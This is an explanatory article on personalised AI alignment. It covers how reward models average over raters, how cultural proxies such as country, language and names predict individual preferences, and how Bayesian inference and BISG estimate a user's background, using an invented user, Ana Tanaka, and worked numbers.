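# Detecting a user's culture and capturing user preferences for personalised AI alignment

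## What culture detection and preference capture are for

Personalised alignment means fitting an AI model's behaviour to an individual user's preferences and values, within limits that hold for everyone. These models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots. To adapt to a user, a model needs information about that user, which culture detection and preference capture provide. Culture detection estimates a person's cultural background from signs such as a name, a language or a place. Preference capture collects and keeps what people state about how they want to be answered. Search engines, advertisers and shopping sites have personalised for decades, but they choose among existing items, while a chatbot has to compose a new answer for each person. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that a chatbot must therefore interpret a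 wider range of signals than clicks and purchases, including past conversations.

### One reward for many raters

Developers normally fit a model to human preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. The Bradley-Terry model usually supplies the link between scores and choices:

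P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the formula gives 50 per cent, and the probability climbs towards certainty as the gap widens.

The formula has no term for the rater. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats. The best-fitting reward is then higher for direct answers by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training pushes the chatbot to be direct with everyone, including the 40 per cent who prefer caveats.

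Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the rater's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They proved that a reward model trained without this context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The Borda count depends on how often people prefer an answer, not on how much it matters to them. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent are well off and each lose one unit of usefulness from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent each gain ten, the average customer gains 1.2 units. But the comparisons run four to one against mentioning the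 grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, so real training will only approximate this result.

Developers commonly take a majority vote among raters and treat dissent as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets. Excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly, they found opposed preferences in about 39 per cent of the answer pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. They read small samples of these disagreements and found that more than three quarters were partly due to matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and that few looked like mistakes. Yet reward models scored the contested pairs about as decisively as the pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every individual rating instead of the majority vote.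 People's preferences clearly differ, but the study does not show how much culture contributes, because the team sorted disagreements by features of the answers and did not ask who the raters were.

Both teams also built reward models that estimate a spread of scores for each answer. These models can flag answers that divide people but cannot identify which side a particular user is on.

### Putting the user into the formula

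Personalised alignment makes the reward depend on the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this reward as r(x, y, u), for prompt x, answer y and user u. Guan and colleagues treat the pooled preference as the average of the personal ones. They give a simple formula for the personal score, which multiplies the user's stance on each quality, from −1 to 1, by the answer's rating on that quality and sums the results.

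Averaging scores across users can hide their individual preferences. In an invented example, draft A rates 0.9 on directness and 0.2 on formality, while draft B rates 0.3 and 0.8. Each user's score for a draft is the sum of its ratings multiplied by the user's stances on those traits. A user with stances of 0.8 on directness and −0.2 on formality scores A at 0.68 and B at 0.08. Another, with stances of −0.5 and 0.6, scores A at −0.33 and B at 0.33. The average scores are nearly equal, at 0.175 for A and 0.205 for B, although each user clearly prefers a different draft. Real stances may also vary with context, since the same person may want formality at work and none at home, but most studies hold them constant for convenience.

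Gârbacea argues in a position paper that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, but concedes that it can also trap users in filter bubbles, lock in their present values and make them easier to manipulate. To contain these dangers, Gârbacea proposes safety limits that no preference can override. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well reward models judge individual users' preferences, the best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76 per cent accuracy in every domain.

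The other difficulty is a lack of data. One person seldom gives enough feedback to learn from, so developers borrow data from groups of users who seem to share preferences, as Xie and colleagues describe. At a cold start, the system has no record of the user at all. People who share the user's cultural background then look like a useful group to borrow from, and this is the source of most of the interest in detecting culture.

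### Ana Tanaka's question

Ana Tanaka, an invented user, grew up in São Paulo, lives in Toronto and writes in English. She asks a chatbot how to tell her manager about a mistake in the manager's report.

Much of a good answer could differ from one person to the next. It could offer a plain sentence, "The total on page four is wrong", or a question that lets the manager find the error. A draft message could open with a first name or a title. The advice on hierarchy could be to raise the matter privately first or to say it in the team meeting. Currency and units of measurement could also differ. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, chose units for their experiments as a relatively safe thing to adapt, because units, unlike manners, are standardised within a country. They still had to leave British users out of the questions on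 distance and room size, since Britain mixes metric and imperial. In Ana's case, the currency should be the one the report uses.

Other parts of the answer should not depend on where Ana grew up. Her upbringing does not affect whether the total is wrong, and her legal position as an employee depends on her workplace in Toronto. If the error concerns a safety limit, the answer should tell any user that somebody has to correct it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes a similar distinction in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which says that a local version of the chatbot can speak differently but has to present the same facts with the same balance everywhere. This is a stated policy, and the distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. Advice on hierarchy is a borderline case, because an answer that counselled Ana to keep quiet out of deference would change what happens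 to the report, whatever its tone.

### Culture and its stand-ins

Cultural background here means the shared norms, conventions and references a person has learned. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined the word. When researchers do define culture, the definition tends to be broad. According to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), the most common definition in the field is the artefacts and practices that a social group shares, and the group is most often a country.

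Researchers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture, instead of a definition. Adilazuarda and colleagues separate demographic proxies, such as region, language, religion or ethnicity, from semantic ones, such as food, kinship terms or etiquette. A study of festivals in Indonesia would use one of each. Region served as a proxy in 37 of 90 papers, language in 35 and both together in 17. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers in *CultureMINE* and still found language, nationality, region and demographic group used as proxies for culture. They warn that these proxies capture different things and are not interchangeable.

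Ana grew up in Brazil, lives in Canada, and speaks a language shared by people on several continents. Her surname suggests a link to Japan, where she may never have been. A detector that returns one label discards most of this information, and even a correct country label gives only limited information about one person.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) object to the labelling itself, arguing in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that proxies turn something fluid and dependent on context into a static stereotype. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who observed that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, and that only somebody who knows the setting can tell that the wink is a message. Geertz called an account that includes such meaning a "thick description", and Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce similarly "thick outputs". To do so, a model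 must represent the particular cultural context in play, be able to write with that degree of nuance, and anchor its answer in what the user's prompt states or implies. On this view, a model can be culturally aligned only within a given exchange, not in general.

Anthropologists have long moved in this direction. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trace this shift from Franz Boas, who rejected lists of traits, through Geertz to Erving Goffman, who saw culture as something people perform in everyday dealings with each other. Most of the 20 benchmarks they examined still treat culture as facts to recall or attitudes to survey. In Ana's office, "Could we look at page four again?" might be polite or evasive, and knowing her country of birth isn't enough to tell which.

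Both papers argue a position without testing a system. Orlowski and colleagues also reject accuracy scores in favour of ethnographic study and user feedback, which leaves developers with no quick way to tell a thick output from a thin one. Proxies also have a reasonable defence, since Adilazuarda and colleagues call them a sensible strategy for measuring whether models serve some populations worse than others. This defence is much weaker for a system that labels Ana and then tailors its responses to that label.

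### Inferring and asking

A system can learn about Ana by inferring or by asking. It infers from cues, which are anything in the input or account data that carries information about a user's background. Cues can be slight, such as the thermometer bought at Fnac.com and the phone number in the French format that Miao and colleagues used to suggest a user from France. An inferred attribute is something the system concludes from cues without the user having said it. Asking produces a declared preference, which is something the user stated about how they want to be treated or answered, such as "be blunt with me".

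Culture detection and preference capture are easy to confuse when a user volunteers a fact. If Ana mentions that she grew up in São Paulo, she has not said how she wants her questions answered. A system that then softens its wording has inferred a preference from where she grew up. Guan and colleagues accordingly count self-reported demographics as implicit signals of preference, along with browsing patterns and old posts. Inferring preferences takes no effort from the user and can work from the first message, but wrong guesses do harm. Asking Ana what she prefers takes up her time, and she may not know what she wants until she has seen an answer.

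A working system picks up cues from Ana's message and account and may infer her background from them. It may also ask for her preferences, on a settings page or in the conversation. It stores the results in a user profile, ideally with the provenance of each entry, meaning where it came from, when, and whether Ana stated or confirmed it. The system then uses the profile to answer the question about the manager. Consent matters at every step, since Ana may never have agreed to let a company keep a guess about her origins.

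### PRISM and Community Alignment

Much of the evidence on this chain comes from two public datasets that link people's ratings of chatbot answers to facts about the people. In November and December 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 online workers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first filled in a survey on their demographics, including country of birth and residence, described their values in their own words, and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality or creativity. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, some on any topic they liked and others on their values or on a controversy, and scored each answer on a sliding scale recorded as 1 to 100. The British and American samples roughly match the census, but the full sample skews White, Western and educated, and everyone wrote in English.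 Among the American participants, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being somebody's first choice.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment Dataset, which was collected for Meta and is larger than PRISM, with a smaller share of English. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers at each turn and explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, against six in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. Ordinary sampling had kept producing near-identical answers, and annotators could not show a preference for answers they never saw, so the researchers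 also prompted a model to write answers that expressed different values.

Later studies often use only part of this material. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses only the English conversations, which come from 1,220 people in India and the United States. It lists age, education, ethnicity, gender and political stance for these people, and for PRISM it also lists religion, English proficiency, and regions of birth and residence. PRISM could therefore record somebody like Ana as born in one country and living in another, while Community Alignment would not have included her because it has no annotators from Canada.

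## How much a cultural label says about one person

Suppose a chatbot had reliable information that Ana Tanaka grew up in Brazil. How much this helps depends on how alike Brazilians are and how much they differ from everyone else. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that country can serve as a proxy for culture only if values vary little within countries and a great deal between them, two conditions that a single statistic can measure.

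### Splitting the variation

Take any scale on which people can differ, such as how acceptable they find it to correct a manager openly. The variance is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean, and it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = between-country variance + within-country variance

The between-country part of the variation measures how far country means lie from the overall mean, and the within-country part measures how far people lie from their own country's mean.

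With no information about a user, a system minimises its average squared error by predicting the overall mean, and that error equals the total variance. Given the user's country, it should predict that country's mean, which reduces the error to the within-country variance. The share of squared error that the label removes is therefore the between-country share of the total variance, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. This is the most a label can do by itself, because the calculation assumes that the system has the exact mean for every country.

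Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 10 per cent of the variance lies between them. If each group's mean lies a distance m from the overall mean and the standard deviation within each group is s, then m² / (m² + s²) = 0.1, which gives m = s/3. The two means are 2s/3 apart, or about 0.67 within-group standard deviations. Now draw one person at random from each group. If scores follow a bell curve, the difference between the two people averages 0.67s but has a standard deviation of 1.41s, so in about 32 per cent of pairs the order is the reverse of what the averages suggest. The same sum for other shares gives:

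| Share of variance between groups | Gap between the means, in within-group standard deviations | Pairs in reverse order | Fall in typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.41 | 39% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 32% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 24% | 11% |
| 31% | 1.34 | 17% | 17% |

A coin toss would get 50 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order.

### Measured shares

Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used the value scales of Geert Hofstede, whose 1980 book made national averages the standard way to compare cultures. Country accounted for between 16 per cent (individualism) and 21 per cent (power distance) of the variation in scores. Power distance, the extent to which people with less power accept inequality as normal, is close to the subject of Ana's question.

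These shares are too high for individuals because each data point was the average of a whole sample, and averaging hides the differences among the people in it. For individual answers, Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's figure of 4.2 per cent and a later reanalysis of his data that found 1 to 7 per cent. Those figures may be too low, since answers to single survey questions contain random noise that no label could predict.

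The share also depends heavily on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated it for 243 items in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Country explained 31 per cent of the variation on sexuality and 26 per cent on religion, but only 11 per cent on trust and 9 per cent on attitudes to science and technology. People differed more within countries than between them in every domain. The ranking of topics hardly changed when the team grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone instead.

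Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found that people in different countries agree more than they disagree about which values matter most. They used three sets of survey data, the largest covering 62 countries and 84,887 people. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values linked to autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values showed a pattern that suggested a shared national culture. The two studies are compatible if people share broad priorities but disagree about what religion or sexual morality requires.

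Ana's question touches on conformity and power distance, where a country label is more likely than usual to be informative. But Taras and colleagues found that occupation, sorted into just seven categories, accounted for nearly half of the variation in power distance, compared with about a fifth for country. Both figures come from sample averages, so they overstate the effect on individuals, but they suggest that Ana's job may be a better guide to her deference than her birthplace.

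### The average and the person

The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a description of each member. A system commits it when it infers from Brazil's high power distance score that Ana, a Brazilian user, defers to managers. Hofstede warned against this and insisted that his scales are only for comparing nations. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a builder a few blocks away.

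Communication style, which matters most for the wording of Ana's draft, seems to follow the same pattern. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) cites cross-cultural studies in which individual traits predicted communication preferences better than country did. The paper therefore assigned communication styles to its simulated people at random instead of basing them on cultural region.

The people who use a chatbot may also be atypical of their country. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* used survey data from 268,992 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people are culturally closer to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. If a chatbot's users in some country are mostly graduates, that country's average will understate how close they are to WEIRD societies.

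In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether four language models could infer readers' country from the phrases they did not understand in English book reviews. Fifty readers from India, Mexico and the United States had marked the phrases, and the models ranked the three countries by how likely each was to be the source of the marks. The models mostly beat chance when given the pooled marks of all readers from one country on a review, but did little better than chance when given everything a single reader had marked. They also struggled to predict what a described reader would find unfamiliar. All four flagged "FDA", the American food and drug regulator, even for readers whose histories suggested that they knew American culture well. The sample is small and the models are now old, but relying on a country label after the user's own record has contradicted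 it is an example of the ecological fallacy.

More detailed information about a person recovers more of what a cultural label misses. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes simulated survey respondents, each built from about 60 words on matters such as trust, civic engagement and religion, that still lost much of the variation among real people. It contrasts them with an experiment by Park and colleagues (2024), who gave a model two-hour interviews with real participants. The model reproduced participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later, but few users would sit through a two-hour interview before using an assistant.

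### Conventions

Country predicts some things very well. Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to values and grant that country may be the best available proxy for language, customs and artefacts. Country also predicts units of measurement, currency and date formats, because these only work if nearly everyone nearby uses the same ones. People learn them at school and have to use them in shops and on forms.

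Comparing the variance between countries with the total variance shows how much a country label helps predict one person's habits. Suppose two countries are the same size, and 98 per cent of people in one write the day before the month, but only 2 per cent do in the other. If each person scores 1 for day first and 0 for month first, the total variance is 0.25 and the between-country variance is 0.48², or 0.23. Knowing a person's country therefore removes 92 per cent of the squared error in predicting their score. A system that uses the country to interpret "03/04" will seldom be wrong, though it will do worse where habits are mixed.

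Most conventions, however, depend on where a person is now. Ana grew up in São Paulo but needs Canadian paper sizes because she works in Toronto. An assistant can choose the right size from her location setting, without estimating her culture.

### The default without a label

The argument so far that a label is a weak guide to values assumes that a system without one would guess the mean for all of humanity, but language models lean towards the norms of certain English-speaking countries. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) built 9,261 everyday scenarios from published descriptions of norms in 75 countries and asked three open-weight models for advice. When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the documented norm 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the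 country cut that gap to between 7 and 9 points. It also changed the models' internal state least for the United States, as though that country were already the default.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found a similar default in four frontier models. They asked each model to rate how appropriate 150 everyday behaviours were, first without naming a society and then for each of 90 societies. In three of the four models, the ratings without a society were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The ratings without a society were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. When ranked by how closely each society's survey answers matched those ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th out of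 90.

A skewed default changes the sum. For a group with mean μ, a system that always guesses g has an average squared error of

within-group variance + (μ − g)²

The earlier example had two groups, with 10 per cent of the variance between them. If the default is the first group's mean, the label does not help members of that group. For the second group, the error without a label is 1 + 0.67², or 1.44, times the within-group variance, and the correct label removes 31 per cent of it. So a label that is nearly useless on average can still help people whose country lies far from the default. This is the best argument for using a label, and it depends on the model having an accurate estimate of the country's average.

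### Cultural prompting

The simplest way to use a label is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer for, or as, someone from a given country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test, on five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Each model answered ten survey questions that place a country on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then asked the models for the answers of an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

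Naming a country in the prompt cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and that country's survey results from 2.42 to 1.57. Most of the gains came where the default answers had been furthest off, and for Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But in 19 to 29 per cent of countries and territories, depending on the model, prompting did not help or made the match worse. GPT-4o's default answers had matched Finland's almost perfectly, at 0.20, but naming Finland raised the distance to 2.43, apparently because the model exaggerated the values it associated with the country.

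Later tests with newer models had similarly mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), cultural prompting reduced the total distance to six countries for seven of eight models, but the United States remained the best match and France was a worse match than expected. The language of the prompt also matters. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), cultural prompts in English cut the combined distance to the United States and China by 18.7 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for prompts in Chinese. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to optimise the wording of the prompt, but some combinations of model and country remained hard to align.

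How a prompt uses the user's country can matter as much as whether it mentions the country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models. They compared telling the model where the user was from, asking it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers started 0.343 away from the survey results. Mentioning the user's country changed the answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to the survey results. Asking for a prediction brought them 0.073 closer. Qwen3-235B's answers moved slightly further away when the prompt mentioned the user's country, while the wording made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

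The version of the prompt that mentions the user's country resembles a personalised chatbot, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a model will adapt once "the user is from Brazil" is in a profile. But this is a weak test of personalisation, because the prompt did not ask the model to adapt, and there is no obvious reason for a model to change its stated opinion on democracy based on the user's country.

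Eriksson and colleagues asked for predictions directly, and the models still did badly. Their benchmark was survey ratings from more than 25,000 people, mostly students. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Prompts in the local language helped modestly, but no model recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

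A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation between societies. If country accounts for 10 per cent of the variation among people, a model's picture of the country would account for about 1 per cent of that variation. This estimate is rough because it combines different kinds of data. The figure would be higher for topics like sexuality, where countries differ more and models are more accurate, but it may well be about right for how to talk to a manager.

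Two of the recent studies come close to Ana's situation. In one of Arif and colleagues' scenarios, a colleague in Thailand presents a project plan with several errors, and the benchmark counts advice to point them out indirectly as correct. Naming the country raised the share of open-ended advice that fitted the documented norms by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points across the three models. That is a large effect, but the score measures agreement with a published description of the country, so a system could score very well while giving poor advice to a blunt Thai engineer. When the prompt named the country and added a false statement about its norms, only 16 to 43 per cent of the advice fitted the true norm, less than when the prompt gave no cultural information.

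In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 questions from an online forum about interpersonal problems, a quarter of them about work. For each of twelve languages, including Portuguese, the models answered every question once in English as a "native speaker" of the language and once in the language itself. The researchers then translated the native-language answers into English. The English persona used warmer words but gave less concrete help. When the models had to choose a course of action, the persona favoured confrontation more often and indirect approaches less. Ana could therefore get different advice about her manager depending on how the developer represented Brazil. Won and Hu did not compare either version with what real speakers would advise, so we don't know which is closer.

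### People with several backgrounds

A single country label cannot correctly describe somebody like Ana, who grew up in Brazil and lives in Canada. Tao and colleagues' prompt used the same country for birth and residence, so no version of it fits her. Taras and colleagues sorted people by country of residence, which would count Ana as Canadian and her Brazilian upbringing as part of the variation within Canada. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise compared models with people interviewed in each country, regardless of where they had grown up. The evidence on cultural prompting is therefore of little use for understanding migrants, who may benefit most from a system that handles background well.

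People who never moved can have several backgrounds too. Taras and colleagues point out that Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. They also note that in some regions, people share a culture with their neighbours across the border but not with others in their own country.

Adding a second label describes Ana better but leaves little data for each combination of labels. The 90 societies in Eriksson and colleagues' survey form 8,010 combinations of different countries of birth and residence. Even if all 25,000 participants had been migrants, spread evenly, there would have been only about three for each combination. "Raised in Brazil, living in Canada" also leaves out how old Ana was when she moved, what her family spoke at home and what, if anything, her Japanese surname means to her.

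Averaging the two countries is no better, because somebody who is formal with relatives and informal at the office would get a half-formal answer that suits neither setting. It makes more sense to ask which background, if any, is relevant to each part of the reply. A comparison with Brazil might help Ana if she brings up home. But how frankly she can speak to her manager depends on the two of them and their office, and a system could learn more about that from one sentence by Ana than from either country's average.

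## Inferring a background from cues, and how accurate it is

A chatbot has some cues about a user's background before she says anything about herself. For example, it may have her account name, Ana Tanaka, a message in English, and a connection from Toronto. How well these cues support a guess about where she grew up depends on how strongly each one points to a particular country and on what share of the system's users grew up there.

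### The available cues

No cue measures culture directly. Each measures something close to it, and misleads about people for whom the two come apart.

| Cue | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | A language the user can write | Which of the countries sharing that language the user comes from, if any |
| Dialect and second-language traces | Where the user learned the language, or which language came first | Practised writers, and anyone who uses a spelling checker or an AI editor |
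| Name | Descent, the parents' taste, sometimes a marriage | Where the person grew up |
| Network location | Where the connection joins the internet | Upbringing, and the true location of travellers and users of private networks |
| Device locale | The language and region in the device's settings | Users who kept the factory setting or work on an employer's computer |
| Cultural references | Knowledge of a shop, newspaper or celebrity | Whether the user grew up there, moved there or is planning a holiday |
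| Topics | What the user needs that day | Most differences in background, since people everywhere need similar things |
| Stored history | All of these cues over months | Changes in the user's life, and other people who share the account |

Language looks like the strongest of these cues. In a small trial, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, and the model they tested easily identified the user's country, even from the question alone. But all the French speakers in the trial were supposed to be from France and all the Portuguese speakers from Brazil, so the trial didn't test whether the model could distinguish between countries that share a language, such as Brazil, Portugal and Angola.

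Ana writes in English, but in Toronto that is very weak evidence of her background. Her wording may give subtler clues. Miao and colleagues cite Rabinovich and colleagues (2018), who found that a writer's choice among English synonyms gives some indication of their native language. Ana might also write "actually" when she means "currently", because of the Portuguese *atualmente*, which means "currently". Speakers of French, Spanish and German make the same mistake, so it would suggest a European first language but not Brazil in particular.

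*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit cultural concepts, such as idioms and honorifics, from latent signals, such as tone, formality and indirectness. The latent signals are closer to what a personalised answer would adapt, but harder to attribute to a culture. If Ana's question is terse, she may come from a place where people are blunt, be in a hurry, or not bother with courtesies when writing to a machine.

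Some cues reach the model without the user typing them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, point out that coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's e-mail address in the model's context, and that models can identify some authors from writing style alone. An e-mail address often contains a full name and an employer, though the user may not think of it as part of their question.

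### Bayes' rule and Ana's name

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine cues:

P = P(cues | background) × P / P(cues)

P(background) is the base rate, the share of the system's users who have that background. P(cues | background) is the likelihood, the share of people with that background who would show those cues. P(cues) is the same for every background, so a system can leave it out and scale the final results to add up to 100 per cent.

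Suppose the system serves a million people in Toronto and considers only three places where they could have grown up. All the numbers are invented.

| | Japan | Brazil | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Likelihood of the surname Tanaka | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Likelihood of the first name Ana | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Probability after the surname | 65% | 3% | 32% |
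| Probability after both names | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Without a name, the system's best guess is Canada, where 980,000 of its users were raised, compared with 10,000 each in Japan and Brazil. The surname Tanaka belongs to 100 of the users raised in Japan, 5 of those raised in Brazil and 49 of those raised in Canada. Japan accounts for 65 per cent of these 154 Tanakas, so it becomes the best guess. The first name Ana is rare in Japan and common in Brazil. Multiplying the number of Tanakas in each group by the share of that group named Ana gives an expected 0.05 Ana Tanakas raised in Japan, 0.15 in Brazil and 0.098 in Canada, so the best guess changes to Brazil, at 50 per cent.

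The final guess is correct for Ana, but on these numbers it would be wrong for half of the people who share her name, and a third of them grew up in Canada. The estimates depend heavily on the base rates. A system that treated the three countries as equally common would put Brazil at 75 per cent and Canada at half of one per cent. Knowing that Ana writes in English would barely change the estimates, because nearly everyone who uses the service in Toronto writes in English, wherever they grew up.

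### When cues depend on each other

Multiplying the two likelihoods is correct only if first names and surnames are independent within each background. Brazilians called Tanaka must be called Ana as often as other Brazilians are. They may not be, since some families with Japanese surnames also give their children Japanese first names. If only 1 per cent of Brazilian Tanakas are called Ana, instead of 3 per cent, Brazil's probability falls to 25 per cent and Canada is again the best guess, at 49 per cent, even though all the figures in the table are correct.

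Cues that repeat each other cause a different error. Suppose Ana's e-mail address is her first name and surname, and the system treats the address as fresh evidence with the same likelihoods as the names. The probability of Brazil then jumps from 50 to 90 per cent, although the address adds no information. Real accounts often contain overlapping cues, such as a Portuguese keyboard, a Brazilian newspaper and a São Paulo phone number, so each adds less than it would alone. A stored history can make the problem worse by presenting the same fact again in every conversation.

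### Inferring race from surname and address

Researchers in the United States have long used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate a person's race from their surname and address. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation, developed the standard version in 2009, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023). BISG remains in use because official records often don't include race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, used an improved version because California, like most states, does not collect race when people register to vote.

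For race r, surname s and area g, the formula is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the racial groups. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) describes the steps. The person applying the method looks up the surname in a Census list, which gives the share of people with that surname who belong to each group. For each group, they then divide its population in the area by its total population and multiply the result by the surname share. Finally, they scale the products to add up to 1. The Census list contains 162,254 surnames and covers about 90 per cent of the population.

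Suppose half the people with a particular surname are Black and half are White. In an affluent area that is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and five in 10,000 White Americans, BISG would give anyone with that surname an 83 per cent probability of being White. If an analyst keeps only the most likely label, every Black resident with the surname is recorded as White. *STRATA* (2025) cites Argyle and Barber (2024), who found that BISG often misclassifies minorities in affluent neighbourhoods in this way. BISG's overall error rate on Florida voters was 15.1 per cent. That would be a poor result in a state where 85 per cent of voters belonged to one group, since always guessing that group would do as well.

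The errors are also strongly correlated with race, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), and *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) found consistently poor relative accuracy for small groups. One cause is BISG's assumption that surname and area are independent within each race. Patels and Nguyens both count as Asian, for example, but may live in different suburbs. An extension of BISG adds the first name and has to assume that all three cues are independent given race, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains. Ana's calculation made the same assumption about her two names.

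BISG is better suited to describing populations than individuals. An auditor who adds up probabilities over 10,000 borrowers can expect many of the errors to cancel. Errors that lean towards the majority will not cancel, and *STRATA* warns that they can hide real disparities even when overall accuracy is high. A chatbot must make a guess about a single user, so it has no other cases to offset an error. BISG also predicts race, which is itself a proxy for culture. From the surname Tanaka it would lean towards "Asian", which would not reveal a user's connection to São Paulo.

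### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives each user in a group a 50 per cent probability of having grown up in Brazil, about half of them should have grown up there. The system that counted Ana's e-mail address as fresh evidence is not calibrated, because it gives a 90 per cent probability to each user in a group where half are Brazilian.

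Calibration matters because how a system should use a guess depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong. If a guess about Ana's background has a 50 per cent chance of being right, the system might ask her or leave her background out of the answer. At 90 per cent, acting on the guess could seem justified. But a calibrated system can still be useless. Under the invented base rates, a system that gives every user in Toronto a 98 per cent probability of having grown up in Canada is perfectly calibrated, but it never detects anyone who grew up elsewhere.

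Predictions that are well calibrated overall can also be wrong for particular groups. If half of the users given a 50 per cent chance of being Brazilian are Brazilian, the share might still be 70 per cent among recent arrivals and 30 per cent among people whose grandparents emigrated. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* partly addresses this problem by adjusting predictions until they agree with known totals, such as how many voters of each race a state has and how many people with each surname live in each place. The results are only as accurate as those totals. A chatbot company seldom has such totals for where its users grew up, so it would have to ask a sample of them to check calibration.

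### Conversations with planted cues

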